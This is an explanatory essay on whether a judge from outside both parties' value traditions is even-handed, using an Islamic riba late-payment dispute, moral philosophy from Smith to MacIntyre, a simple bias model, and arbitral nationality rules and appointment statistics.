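# Judging parties whose values the judge does not share

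## What does it mean for a judge to share none of the parties' values?

When two parties cannot settle a dispute, they may hand it to a third person. This is harder when they belong to different value traditions, meaning bodies of shared standards (religious, legal, moral or cultural) by which members judge conduct. Each side distrusts an insider, a judge who belongs to the other side's tradition. One old remedy is an outside judge, who belongs to neither tradition. People who choose an outside judge usually hope for an even-handed one, inclined towards neither party before hearing the case. Distance from both traditions may make the judge even-handed, but it may also replace an insider's predictable bias with one that the parties cannot foresee.

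The outside judge can now be an AI system. Companies and individuals use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, to buy, sell and negotiate. An agent that faithfully serves a devout client will argue for that client's standards, and the other side's agent will argue for its own client's. If the two deadlock, a third AI system can give a quick and cheap ruling, though its makers probably built it with neither client in mind. A human arbitrator hears a few hundred cases in a career, but a single model could decide millions, and any consistent bias would affect all of them.

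A small commercial dispute shows what such a judge has to decide. A borrower must pay a lender $100,000 by 1 March. According to the lender's records, the money arrives on 1 June, and the contract adds a late-payment charge of $1,500. The lender comes from a commercial tradition in which lenders charge for the use of money. The borrower, a Muslim whose religion forbids riba (interest or usury), refuses to pay the charge.

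### Four kinds of distance

"Neutral" can mean that the judge of this quarrel has no stake in the outcome, no tie to either party, no commitment to either value tradition, or no knowledge of either tradition. A judge can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. A judge who owns shares in the lender has a stake. A judge who used to be the lender's lawyer has a tie, even with nothing to gain. A Muslim judge who has never met either party has no stake or tie, but has a commitment that bears on the case. So does a judge who has spent a career in commercial lending and regards interest as simply the cost of money, though people notice that commitment less often because so much of the commercial world shares it.

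Knowing a party's values is also separate from sharing them. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) discusses an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An Orthodox Jew who knows little about Rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in it, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that the friend is reporting what Orthodox Judaism requires and does not accept it as binding. Likewise, an outside judge in the riba dispute could be a leading scholar of Islamic finance or someone who has never heard the word *riba*.

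Legal writers classify these distances differently and have no settled vocabulary for them. Papayannis (2016), in *Independence, impartiality and neutrality in legal adjudication*, proposes three duties. Independence means resisting outside pressure, and in international arbitration people usually assess it by checking for family, social or business ties. Impartiality means having no prejudice towards the parties and no personal interest in the result. Neutrality, for Papayannis, is an attitude to the law. A neutral judge reasons from the values that the law supplies and sets aside personal ones, even while disagreeing with the law. This duty is relevant even when a judge shares none of the parties' values, because the judge still has personal values to set aside.

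Papayannis gives little weight to what some writers call nearness, meaning that a judge shares a nationality or culture with one party. Papayannis sees no ground for objection unless nearness exposes the judge to pressure, in which case the fault is a lack of independence, or clouds the judge's view of a party, in which case the fault is a lack of impartiality. English law takes a similar position. In *Locabail v Bayfield* (1999), quoted in the case note *Adverse Comments by Judge Need not be Show of Bias*, the Court of Appeal could not conceive of a sound objection based on a judge's religion or ethnic or national origin. Papayannis goes further than the English judges, however, and would have judges withdraw if they publicly hold strong religious views that conflict with the values of the applicable law.

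The argument about nearness has merit, but it assumes that someone can tell when nearness has affected the reasoning, and Papayannis concedes that often nobody can. An arbitrator who unknowingly thinks of Argentines as people who default may hold Argentine parties to a stricter standard. No single award would reveal this, but a long run of awards might, so the evidence on outside judges has to come from many cases.

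### Three kinds of question

The judge in the riba dispute must decide whether the payment was late, whether the charge counts as riba, and whether the ban on riba should govern the contract. In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), the US Supreme Court similarly divided a bankruptcy judge's work into choosing a legal test, finding the facts, and deciding whether the facts met the test.

Whether a payment was late is a question of fact, of the kind the Court described as "who did what, when or where, how or why". An answer is accurate if it matches what happened. Bank records will usually settle the question, and a Muslim and a banker would read them the same way.

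Deciding whether the charge is riba means applying a standard. The Supreme Court noted that some questions of this kind depend on the details of one case, while others require the judge to work out what the standard means. Riba disputes can be of either kind, and Islamic authorities disagree about late payment. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Installment Sales* (1990), a resolution by a council of jurists, forbids a solvent buyer to delay an instalment but also forbids the seller to charge for the delay. The seller may instead take a mortgage as security, or agree with the buyer in advance that a default makes the remaining instalments due early. The Academy's *Resolution on the Problem of Arrears in Islamic Financial Institutions* (2003) repeats the ban on late charges and allows penalty clauses only in contracts where the basic obligation is not a debt. IslamWeb's *Banks Imposing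 Administration Fee if Loan Repayment is Delayed* (2025), a religious opinion given in answer to a reader, treats even a fee said to cover staff time as riba.

Others are more permissive. *Payment of Late Payment Amount* (2021), a rule of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), lets the party that receives a late-payment sum cover its actual costs from it, but not the return it could have earned on the money. The rest must go to charity. *Conflicts of Interest between Sharia and International Sale of Goods* (Spagnolo and Bhatti, 2023) describes a Malaysian council that lets banks keep compensation up to an interbank lending rate and add a penalty that goes to charity, provided the two together stay within 10% of the outstanding amount. It also describes the influential view of the Egyptian jurist Al-Sanhuri that the main prohibition is on compound interest, which is interest charged on interest. The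 laws of many Muslim-majority countries reflect this distinction between compound and simple interest.

These readings give four different results for the $1,500 charge. The figures below assume the lender spent $300 chasing the debt, the interbank rate was 2.8% a year (about $700 over three months), and the charge is simple interest.

| Reading of the ban on riba | Borrower pays | Lender keeps | Charity receives |
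|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for delay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Actual costs only | $1,500 | $300 | $1,200 |
| Compensation at the interbank rate, plus a penalty | $1,500 | $700 | $800 |
| Simple interest allowed | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |

Sharing the faith would therefore not settle the matter, since a devout judge trained in one school would strike out a charge that a devout judge trained in another would uphold. A ruling on riba is accurate if it agrees with a standard that both parties accept, and they have to say which version they mean. Once they do, the lender can check whether the judge applied the ban correctly without believing in it. McBride's analysis of the Catholic expert explains how this is possible. McBride reads the expert's "you ought to do this" as a requirement not to combine intending to follow Orthodox Judaism with failing to do the act. Whether the statement is true depends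 partly on what Rabbinical law requires, so an outsider can get it right or wrong, although McBride allows that interpreting the law may sometimes call for moral judgement. The man who asked the expert can also satisfy the requirement by giving up his intention to follow the religion, and the expert's answer does not settle whether he should.

The lender and borrower are really disputing the remaining question, whether the ban on interest should govern their contract. The lender can argue that interest is ordinary compensation, which puts a creditor in the position it would have been in if the borrower had paid on time. The borrower can argue that no contract makes a forbidden gain lawful. Each argument is correct by the standards of its own tradition, and a judge who wants to rank them by a further standard has to supply it.

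Parties sometimes agree in advance on the standard a judge should apply, as they did in *Beximco Pharmaceuticals Ltd & Ors v Shamil Bank of Bahrain EC*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 2004. Shamil Bank, an Islamic institution, had advanced $15 million in each of 1995 and 1996 to companies of the Bangladeshi Beximco group. On paper the bank was buying goods and reselling them at an agreed mark-up, a form of finance that Islamic law permits. The companies fell behind, the parties rewrote the deals as leases, and the companies defaulted again. When the bank sued for about $49.7 million, it was the borrowers who argued, for the first time, that the contracts were disguised loans at interest and therefore void. The contracts were governed by English law, "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a".

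Two experts disagreed about the riba question. Dr Lau, the bank's expert, thought it was enough that the bank's own religious board had certified the agreements and that the bank had paid out the money as agreed. Mr Justice Khan, a retired judge from Pakistan, looked at the substance of the agreements and concluded that the sales were loans, because nobody had used the money to buy the goods. The English judges did not choose between these views. They held that a contract can have only one governing law, that under the applicable treaty this must be the law of a country, and that a general reference to Sharia was too vague to write particular religious rules into the contract. English law therefore applied, and the companies had conceded that they owed the money under it. Lord Justice Potter wrote that if the clause had brought Sharia into the contract, the companies would "have been likely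 to succeed".

The Court of Appeal based its decision on what the parties had agreed, which it could determine from evidence, not on whether charging interest is wrong. Parties who want a religious standard can choose one more clearly, at least in arbitration. Opalesque, a financial publisher, reports that an English court accepted Shia Sharia as the governing law of an arbitration because the Arbitration Act 1996 lets parties have their dispute decided by "other considerations" than a national law.

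When the parties have agreed on nothing, leaving a question out of the law still favours one side. Spagnolo and Bhatti recount an argument over interest among the delegates drafting a United Nations convention on international sales in Vienna in 1980. Iraq's delegate wanted the convention to omit interest or let states opt out of it. The American delegate, John Honnold, objected that courts might read an omission as barring creditors from recovering interest. The final text entitles a creditor to interest but fixes no rate. Saudi Arabia joined in 2023 with a reservation that keeps that article from applying while a minister studies the riba problem. Papayannis makes the same point about individual judges, arguing that they can be neutral only while there is law to apply. On this account, a judge who has to fill a gap can remain independent and impartial, but will fill it with personal evaluations.

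### Error, bias and the right to decide

The kind of mistake a judge makes matters more than the number of mistakes. Suppose the parties have agreed on a standard under which the correct award is $700. One judge awards $500 in one case and $900 in the next, and is too low about as often as too high. These errors are random, and averaging the awards of several such judges reduces them. Another judge, who finds it natural that money should earn a return, awards about $300 too much every time. This error is called systematic bias. It runs in the same direction across cases, so adding more cases or more judges of the same kind does not cancel it.

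A standard formula from statistics puts the two together. If *n* judges share a lean of *b*, and their remaining errors are independent with a spread (standard deviation) of *σ*, the expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

If judges share a lean of $300 and have a spread of $600, a single judge typically misses by about $670, the average of nine by about $360, and the average of a hundred by about $306. Adding more judges with the same lean can't bring the error below $300; that requires judges who lean differently.

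The formula works only if there is a correct award to measure from, and on the governing-law question there is none unless the parties have agreed on one. An observer can still count how often a judge picks the lender's standard over the borrower's, and may find a strong tilt, but calling that tilt an error means taking a side.

Parties also care about who is judging them. Legitimacy is the judge's right to decide. Researchers can't observe it directly, but they can measure acceptance, the parties' willingness to abide by the verdict. The borrower might pay the $1,500 only because the lender could seize a warehouse, while denying that the judge had any right to rule on riba. Another borrower might grant the judge's authority and still refuse to pay. Courts consider acceptance when they require judges to appear impartial. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), which Papayannis discusses, the European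 Court of Human Rights objected that the same man had been both investigating judge and trial judge in a case, partly because courts must inspire confidence in the public and in the accused.

### Three places to look for evidence

International arbitration has the longest record. Parties from different countries submit a dispute to a private tribunal. *The role of culture in international commercial arbitration* describes these tribunals as often sitting in a third country and including arbitrators of several nationalities. Typically each side names one member, called a party-appointed arbitrator, and the presiding arbitrator comes from a different country. Standing international courts raise similar questions about judges who share a nationality with a party.

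Two more settings come from artificial intelligence. A reward model learns from human preferences to score another model's outputs, usually to train that model. An AI judge is a language model asked to grade or choose between outputs or arguments. Researchers can compare the verdicts of either with those of a reference pool, a group of human raters from one culture whose ratings serve as the standard.

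AI debate is a proposed method of overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Most of their test questions have known answers, so they can score the judge's accuracy directly. In the riba dispute, they could score the judge's answer on lateness, and on riba once the parties had picked a reading of it, but not on whose law should govern.

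## Does distance from both parties make a judge even-handed?

### The case for the outsider

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), explained the value of distance by comparing moral judgment to eyesight. From his desk, the lawns, woods and distant mountains outside look no bigger than the small window he sees them through, and far smaller than the room. He can compare the real sizes of the room and the landscape only by imagining himself at another spot, from which he sees both "at nearly equal distances". Smith thought people misjudge interests in the same way. If a man were to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he would snore through the ruin of a hundred million people in China, provided he had never seen them. To weigh his own interest against someone else's, he has to look at both with the eyes of what Smith called the impartial spectator,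 "a third person, who has no particular connexion with either".

Smith's spectator is mostly imaginary. Smith says that when he examines his own conduct, he divides himself into two persons, one who judges and one who is judged. He thought real company also helped, and that strangers helped more than friends because they indulge us less. These are remedies for self-love, which is a problem in most disputes but not the only one. For example, a borrower who would gladly give $1,500 to charity may still refuse to pay it as interest because he objects to interest itself.

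The German sociologist Georg Simmel's 1908 essay *The Stranger* (translated by Kurt Wolff, 1950) describes someone who has settled in a group without having belonged to it from the start, and so has no commitment to its particular ways. Simmel's strangers are chiefly traders, and his classic example is the history of European Jews. His typical example of strangers with authority over a group is the judges that Italian cities brought in from outside, because "no native was free from entanglement in family and party interests". Medieval cities usually hired this official, whom historians call the podestà, from another town for a fixed term, often a year or less.

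The podestà is good evidence that people who distrust one another will pay for a judge without local ties. It is weaker evidence about judges whose values differ from those of the parties. A judge from the next city had no relatives in the quarrel, but broadly shared the litigants' religion and their ideas about property, debt and honour. The cities hired outsiders to get distance from local families and factions, which did not require a judge from outside their value tradition.

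Simmel described objectivity as a mixture of distance and nearness, of indifference and involvement, so he did not think that more distance always meant more objectivity. The inhabitants of Sirius, he wrote, are not strangers to us in any useful sense, because they do not exist for us at all. The stranger lives close enough to hear things, and people often confess to a stranger what they would hide from someone close to them. Simmel also saw dangers in the stranger's freedom from habit, piety and precedent. The stranger judges by more general ideals, which a litigant whose whole case rests on piety or precedent might consider a defect.

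The freedom also has limits. *The Uses of the Stranger* (2006) cites Margaret Wood's 1934 observation that a group may expel a newcomer, adopt them unconditionally, or accept them on conditions. Simmel's stranger is accepted on conditions. A judge whom a city accepts this way can lose the post, and may therefore be beholden to whoever controls it.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen extended the argument from ties to values, first in "Open and Closed Impartiality" (2002) and then in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He was criticizing John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. According to openDemocracy, Sen accepts that the veil keeps out vested interests, but objects that nobody from outside examines the values of the people behind it. Sen calls this closed impartiality. If every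 member of a group believes that a spoken promise counts for nothing, they will still believe it behind the veil. Open impartiality brings in the views of outsiders, who may doubt it. In Rawls's defense, *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) argues that his theory has plenty of room for what Sen wants.

Sen claimed Smith's spectator as his model, but Bréban and Gilardone (2020) point out in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account* that Smith's spectator is an imagined figure who helps one person judge their own conduct, whereas Sen's spectators are real observers who take part in public discussion. Their outside views are supposed to change what a community believes about justice. This is a good reason to hear outsiders but a much weaker reason to let one of them decide, since an outsider brings assumptions too, and under open impartiality, somebody else would examine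 those.

People also may not listen. Bréban and Gilardone discuss an objection by Shapiro, who doubted that people would change their beliefs in this way unless self-interest or coercion pushed them. They answer with Smith's account of sympathy, in which people gradually come to see their own conduct as others see it. But Smith was pessimistic about disputes between groups. When two nations quarrel, neutral nations are the only impartial spectators, and they are so far away that citizens on either side ignore them. In a country split by faction, the few people who stay impartial lose the confidence of both sides.

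Even if the parties do listen, the outsider still has to decide by some standard, and one of Sen's examples shows that impartiality does little to select it. Three children are quarrelling over a flute. Anna is the only one who can play it, Bob is poor and has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen holds that each claim is reasonable and rests on impartial grounds. Three judges who had never met the children could therefore give the flute to three different children without being biased towards any child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about the word "impartial". Someone who is impartial between job candidates chooses on merit, while a parent who is impartial between children gives them equal care without considering merit.

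### MacIntyre's reply

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that no standard of justice or of practical reason, the thinking by which people decide what to do, stands outside every tradition. The book follows several traditions through Western history, including one that runs from Homer through Aristotle to Thomas Aquinas and another that Aquinas took from the Bible and Augustine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he held that all enquiry takes place within the history and life of some community.

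MacIntyre's main target was liberalism, which tried to provide a framework for individuals to pursue their own ideas of a good life without favouring any of them. He thought it had failed and become another tradition with its own idea of the good. In an interview that the encyclopedia quotes, he accused liberal theories that appeal to universal standards of imposing "unacknowledged domination". If he is right, a judge who shares neither party's tradition still belongs to a third. Like the career lender who regards interest as simply the cost of money, such a judge may apply a standard without noticing it, which makes the standard hard for the parties to challenge.

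Smith's spectator is open to the same criticism. Smith wrote that a person who grew up entirely alone could no more think about the propriety of their own conduct than about the beauty of their own face, because society supplies the mirror. *The impartiality of Smith's spectator* (2018) concludes that the spectator is a product of upbringing and tends to pass on the conventional morals of its society. The paper proposes a small change to Smith's account, in which more than one moral outlook helps to form the conscience.

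The philosopher Bernard Williams was unpersuaded by much of MacIntyre's book. In *Whose justice?*, a review in the London Review of Books, he argued that if liberalism is a tradition, it deserves the same patient treatment MacIntyre gives the others. Even if liberals deceive themselves, he added, "liberal fantasies of impartiality and neutrality" might serve discussion between traditions better than open partisanship. He also asked how we could understand people in another tradition unless we credited them with some standards of reasoning that we share. Two people can disagree about whether patriotism is a good reason for acting and still agree about what reasoning is.

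Williams is right that the parties and the judge must share something. They can all follow an argument, notice a contradiction and agree about what a bank statement records. But these shared standards may not be enough to settle the dispute. Each child can understand the others' claims to the flute, and none of the claims contains a logical mistake.

MacIntyre thought people were not confined to their own traditions, because an adult can learn the language of another tradition as what he called a second first language. Cooper (2015), in *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry*, contrasts this with using a phrasebook. A traveller with a phrasebook matches sentence to sentence, which is enough for getting a taxi to a hotel but not for jokes or poetry. To learn a second first language, MacIntyre says, the adult must become "a child all over again" and pick up the words together with the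 way of life they belong to. The learner has succeeded when they can use a familiar expression in a new way that native speakers would recognise as right. Cooper prefers to treat the two kinds of knowledge as elements of competence that nobody can entirely separate.

A judge with only a superficial knowledge of a religious law can look up past rulings and match the present case to one of them. When no authority has ruled on anything similar, the judge has to work out how people within the tradition would extend its ideas, which requires a deeper understanding. An outsider can acquire that understanding without giving up their own convictions, though probably not in the weeks before a hearing.

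A judge who is fluent in both traditions may still be unable to rank them, and may feel more strongly than anyone else that there is no higher standard for doing so. Chopra (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant*, quotes a passage in which MacIntyre imagines a full member of two language communities, who speaks one language with the older people of the family and village and the other with the world outside. MacIntyre says this sort of life produces problems to which "some version of relativism can be a rational response".

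MacIntyre was not a relativist, and he described a way to choose between traditions. He argued that it can be rational to leave one tradition for another if the second solves problems that the first recognised but could not solve, and explains why the first got stuck. But the evidence for this is the history of both traditions over generations, and a judge has only one case to decide. Cooper also objects, at least to MacIntyre's earlier statement of the idea, that whoever writes that history will describe its successes and failures by the standards of one tradition or another.

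### Equal distance and great distance

Smith wanted a viewpoint equally distant from the two things compared. People who choose an outsider often settle for someone far from both parties, but a simple model shows why such a judge can still be closer to one party than the other. The model uses invented positions for illustration, so it doesn't measure how often real judges lean toward one side.

Imagine values as points on a map. One party stands at *a*, the other at *b*, the judge at *j*, and *m* is the midpoint between the parties. Suppose that the judge dislikes each party's position by the square of its distance from the judge's own. The judge's lean towards *a* is then the dislike of *b* minus the dislike of *a*:

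lean = |*j* − *b*|² − |*j* − *a*|².

Multiplying out the squares gives

|*j* − *b*|² = |*j*|² − 2*j*·*b* + |*b*|²

|*j* − *a*|² = |*j*|² − 2*j*·*a* + |*a*|².

Subtracting the second line from the first removes |*j*|² and leaves

lean = 2*j*·(*a* − *b*) − (|*a*|² − |*b*|²).

The last bracket equals (*a* + *b*)·(*a* − *b*), and since *a* + *b* is twice the midpoint, it also equals 2*m*·(*a* − *b*). Therefore

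lean = 2(*j* − *m*)·(*a* − *b*).

The dot product reflects how far the judge stands from the midpoint *in the direction in which the parties differ*. Distance in any other direction does not affect it.

If the parties are at *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−1, 0), their midpoint is (0, 0) and the formula reduces to four times the judge's first number. The first number represents the value in dispute, and the second represents everything else, on which these parties happen to agree.

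| Judge's position | Distance from midpoint | Dislike of *a* | Dislike of *b* | Lean towards *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 5 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2 |
| (30, 40) | 50 | 2,441 | 2,561 | 120 |

The judges at (0, 5) and (3, 4) are equally foreign to the dispute, since both stand 5 from the midpoint, but the first is even-handed and the second leans clearly towards *a*. A third judge, at (0.5, 0), stands between the parties and is much closer to both, but leans less than the second. Parties who looked only at how remote a judge was could easily reject the third judge and appoint the second.

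The judge at (30, 40) is a harder case because the lean of 120 is by far the largest in the table but only about 2% of this judge's total dislike of the two positions, compared with 23% for the judge at (3, 4). If judges respond to proportions, great distance does make the parties look alike, much as Smith's mountains shrink in his window. This is the model's best argument for remoteness. However, the remote judge must still rule for someone, and if the disputed value hardly separates the parties, the ruling will depend on some other difference between them.

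### When the judge gives the disputed value no weight

In the extreme case, the judge does not care about the disputed value at all. Suppose a family and a company both claim a field. The family's tradition forbids selling ancestral land, while the company's allows owners to sell what they like. The judge considers the land's ancestral status irrelevant and asks only what the parties agreed. The company produces a signed deed of sale. The family says that the grandfather only lent the field, and brings two elders who heard him say so. The judge trusts written documents more than memory and finds for the company.

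This judge has no opinion on the value that divides the parties, and would sincerely deny preferring either. But if one tradition writes its agreements down and the other makes them aloud before witnesses, a preference for written evidence favors the first. Trusting witnesses who give exact dates, or claims that include a sum of money, could have the same effect.

To include this in the model, let the second number now stand for reliance on written records, with the company at (1, 1) and the family at (−1, −1), and let *w* be the weight the judge gives to the disputed value. For a judge at (*x*, *y*), the lean towards the company is 4*wx* + 4*y*. A judge at (−1, 1) agrees with the family about land and with the company about written records. With full weight on both values (*w* = 1), the two agreements cancel and the lean is 0. If the same judge stops caring about land (*w* = 0), the lean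 towards the company becomes 4, so indifference to the disputed value has made the judge less even-handed.

Over many such cases, the judge would be systematically biased toward the company. Suppose the two sides meet in 100 disputes about what was agreed, and each is in the right in 50. The company's claims are on paper and the family's rest on spoken words. The judge recognises a rightful claim 90% of the time when it is on paper and 60% of the time when it is spoken. The company then wins 65 disputes, 45 that it should win and 20 that it should lose, so the judge wrongs the family 20 times and the company 5 times.

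Preferring documents can be reasonable, because memories fade and witnesses may favour their own relatives. If the family's spoken claims were false more often than the company's deeds, the family would deserve to lose more often. But it is hard to find out whether they are, because the side that keeps no records has less evidence to show that the judge was wrong. Someone who knew the family's tradition well could at least explain what counts there as a solemn promise and who has to be present to hear it.

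### What the model leaves out

The model treats rival values as points on a shared map, but MacIntyre and his critics disagree about whether such a map is possible. Cooper quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought that different points of view make sense "only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them". For Davidson this was a reason to doubt that traditions could differ as deeply as some philosophers claim. A follower of MacIntyre could answer that somebody has to draw the axes and decide how much each one counts, and that this person, usually the judge in a real dispute, will do so from within a tradition.

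Squaring the distance also affects the size of a judge's lean, but not which party the judge favours. Without squaring, the judge at (3, 4) leans towards *a* by about 1.2, and moving the judge ten times further out in the same direction barely changes that figure.

The model omits stakes and family ties, although they were the main reason for hiring a podestà. A judge at (0, 5) whose brother works for one of the parties has a lean of 0 in the model but should not hear the case. The model also fixes the judge's position before the hearing, although a good argument may move it.

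The most important case left out is the judge who sets personal values aside to apply a rule that both parties have agreed on. Papayannis called this neutrality and treated it as a duty. If a judge fulfils it perfectly, *j* does not affect the verdict, and an insider and an outsider would decide the same way. The rule takes the judge's place on the map. It may well be closer to one party than to the other, but both accepted it, so the loser's complaint is about the agreement. Judges do not always manage to set their values aside, and the votes of judges on the International Court of Justice are one place to look for signs of failure.

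## How are neutral arbitrators and international judges chosen, and do they decide neutrally?

### The passport rule

Commercial arbitration tries to provide an outside judge mainly through rules about nationality. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), which businesses often choose to run their arbitrations, both restrict the nationality of a sole arbitrator or the president of a three-member tribunal. Under the ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules*, in force since 1 June 2026, a sole arbitrator or president appointed by the ICC's court, an administrative body, "shall not be of the same nationality as any of the parties", although the court may make an exception if no party objects in time. If the right to arbitrate comes from a treaty or an investment protection law, the restriction applies to every member of the tribunal unless the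 parties agree otherwise.

The LCIA's rules (2020) apply a similar bar when the parties have different nationalities. A candidate who shares a nationality with one party can sit alone or preside only if all the parties of other nationalities agree in writing. A company counts as a national of the place where it is incorporated and the place where it has its effective management, and it also takes on the nationalities of its controlling shareholders. A person with two passports counts as a national of both countries. The LCIA expects to publish new rules in 2027, according to The Global Legal Post's *The LCIA's future lies in careful renewal, not wholesale reinvention*.

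The Model Law of UNCITRAL (2006), the UN's trade law commission, is a template for countries' own arbitration laws. Under Article 11, nationality disqualifies nobody from serving as an arbitrator unless the parties have agreed that it should. But under the same article, a court that has to appoint a sole or third arbitrator should consider someone of a different nationality from the parties.

Suppose the lender in the riba dispute is English and the borrower Pakistani. The LCIA's rule would exclude a secular Pakistani banker who charges interest every day, but admit an Egyptian jurist who thinks all interest is forbidden and a Swiss commercial lawyer who has never thought about the matter.

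Lawyers who support the rule have noticed that its rationale is weak. Greineder and Simonova (2026), in *Kinship in a Global Marketplace*, point out that party-appointed arbitrators usually owe the same duty of impartiality as the president, so if sharing a party's nationality endangered impartiality, it should disqualify them too. They find the rules more consistent at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states, which keeps both sides' nationals off a three-member tribunal unless the parties agree otherwise. They still defend a formal test because they doubt anyone could find workable criteria for a quasi-national identity.

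Arbitral institutions have taken the same view when parties asked them to look beyond an arbitrator's formal nationality. In 2020 the LCIA rejected a challenge arguing that a presiding arbitrator's life and career had made him a national of the other party's country, and the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce rejected a similar one. Greineder and Simonova also describe a 2026 challenge in a claim against Austria. The investor argued that a German arbitrator's upbringing in Cold War West Germany would prejudice him against someone whose family had fought for the Soviets. The Permanent Court of Arbitration dismissed this as a generalisation about Germans. That seems right for one named person, but a leaning shared by many people with the same upbringing would be visible only as a generalisation about the group.

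### Equidistance in thought

The Italian lawyer Giorgio Bernini proposed a more demanding standard than nationality. In *Cultural Neutrality* (1989), he defined neutrality as the likelihood that an arbitrator will stay "wholly equidistant in thought and action" throughout the proceedings, whereas impartiality concerns the arbitrator's actual relations with each party. An arbitrator can therefore be impartial without being neutral, for example by treating both sides courteously and honestly while finding one side's way of doing business much easier to understand. In the paper's full title, Bernini calls cultural neutrality "a prerequisite to arbitral justice". Nationality is a poor test of cultural neutrality because citizenship reveals little about how someone thinks.

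Nationality can be a poor guide to an arbitrator's background. Prusinowska (2020), in *Analysing Appointments in International Arbitration*, notes that Stanimir Alexandrov, a frequent ICSID appointee, was the only Eastern European among the 25 arbitrators whom parties and institutions appointed most often. He was listed under Bulgaria, but he had lived in the United States for nearly three decades and had done much of his training and practice there.

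An arbitrator who shares a nationality with none of the parties can still be hostile to one of them. *Unconscious Bias in Arbitration* (Covarrubias Miranda, 2025) discusses the case of Sun Yang, a Chinese Olympic swimmer whom a sports tribunal banned for eight years over a doping test. The tribunal's president, Franco Frattini, was a former Italian foreign minister, and no party was Italian. In 2020 Switzerland's highest court set the decision aside because Frattini had posted abusive tweets about Chinese people in protest at the treatment of dogs. A second tribunal also found against Sun, so the tweets do not prove that the first decision was wrong. The Swiss court could act only because Frattini had made his feelings public, which most arbitrators do not do.

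An arbitrator who is not hostile to either party may still misread the evidence. Kidane (2017), in *Does Cultural Diversity Improve or Hinder The Quality of Arbitral Justice?*, imagines three experienced Europeans deciding a dispute between a Chinese company and an African state over a failed railway. A witness whose identity card is orange calls it yellow. Kidane writes that in many African cultures the word for yellow covers a range of colours including orange, so an African tribunal would probably see nothing wrong with the answer, while a European one might decide that the witness was lying. The example is invented, and Kidane gives no count of such errors, but it illustrates how cultural distance can affect accuracy even on questions of fact, where the parties' values are not in dispute.

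Cultural neutrality is harder to administer than the passport rule because an institution can easily check an arbitrator's passport but has no agreed way to measure whether the arbitrator's thinking is equally distant from both parties'. Parties can write a cultural requirement into their contract. In *Jivraj v Hashwani* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld a clause requiring every arbitrator to be Ismaili. Both parties belonged to the Ismaili Muslim community, so they could agree on an insider to both sides. Parties from two traditions would first have to agree on what counts as neutral between their traditions.

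### Who gets appointed

Arbitrators do not come from each part of the world in rough proportion to its disputes. If they did, the passport rule might matter less, because any lean would vary from one tribunal to the next. Prusinowska's figures for ICSID, cumulative to the end of 2018, compare where the people deciding cases came from with where the states in those cases were. The first column includes conciliators and members of annulment committees as well as arbitrators.

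| Region | Share of appointees | Share of cases, by state party |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 47% | 8% |
| North America | 20% | 4% |
| South America | 11% | 23% |
| South and East Asia and the Pacific | 11% | 7% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4% | 11% |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 3% | 26% |
| Central America and the Caribbean | 2% | 6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2% | 15% |

The other party in an ICSID case is usually a foreign investor. In investment arbitration generally, the investors who brought claims came most often from the United States, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany and Spain. A tribunal can therefore satisfy the nationality rule and still consist of three people from the investor's part of the world.

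The pattern in commercial cases is similar but less extreme. In 2018, British, Swiss, American, French and German arbitrators received the most ICC appointments, while Brazilian and Spanish were among the five most common nationalities of the parties. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce reported 210 arbitrators from Europe, five from North America, five from Asia and three from Australasia, although Russians were its most frequent foreign users and Azerbaijanis also ranked high. About 85% of parties at the LCIA in a typical year come from outside the UK, according to The Global Legal Post, but British was the most common nationality among its arbitrators in 2018.

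International arbitrators also resemble one another in ways that their nationalities don't show. A Brazilian and a Swede who have both spent thirty years in the field may have more in common with each other than with a farmer in their own country. *The role of culture in international commercial arbitration* describes arbitrators as a small, tightly knit group. Prusinowska cites a survey of participants at a world congress on arbitration, which found that the median arbitrator was a 53-year-old man from a developed country with about ten previous appointments.

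Some arbitrators regard this as an achievement. Greineder and Simonova cite Pierre Lalive, who argued in 1984 that a good arbitrator needs an international outlook and must be more than a lawyer from one country. Such a person has left national habits behind, but MacIntyre would ask which habits have replaced them. Part of the answer is in the institutions' rules. The ICC tells its tribunals to take account of the contract and relevant trade usages, and lets them decide by general fairness only if the parties have agreed to it. Most businesses would want this, but a party whose case rests on a religious duty or an unwritten custom is relying on something that such a tribunal is less used to treating as a reason.

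Brekoulakis (2013), in *Systemic Bias and the Institution of International Arbitration*, argues that regulators have concentrated on the visible conduct of individuals, down to whom an arbitrator befriends on Facebook, and have neglected implicit bias that comes from the culture of arbitration. He draws on theories that judges' values depend on how institutions select, train and pay them. He still thinks arbitration has more potential for pluralism than a court, because arbitrators have no tenure, follow no binding precedent, and are chosen by many different people. Judging by the appointment figures, arbitration appears to have used little of that potential, at least as far as nationality is concerned.

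### Votes at the International Court of Justice

Arbitral tribunals often keep their awards secret, so much of the statistical evidence comes from a public court, the United Nations' International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its fifteen judges, no two of the same nationality, for renewable nine-year terms. A state that has no judge of its own nationality on the court may appoint an ad hoc judge for its case.

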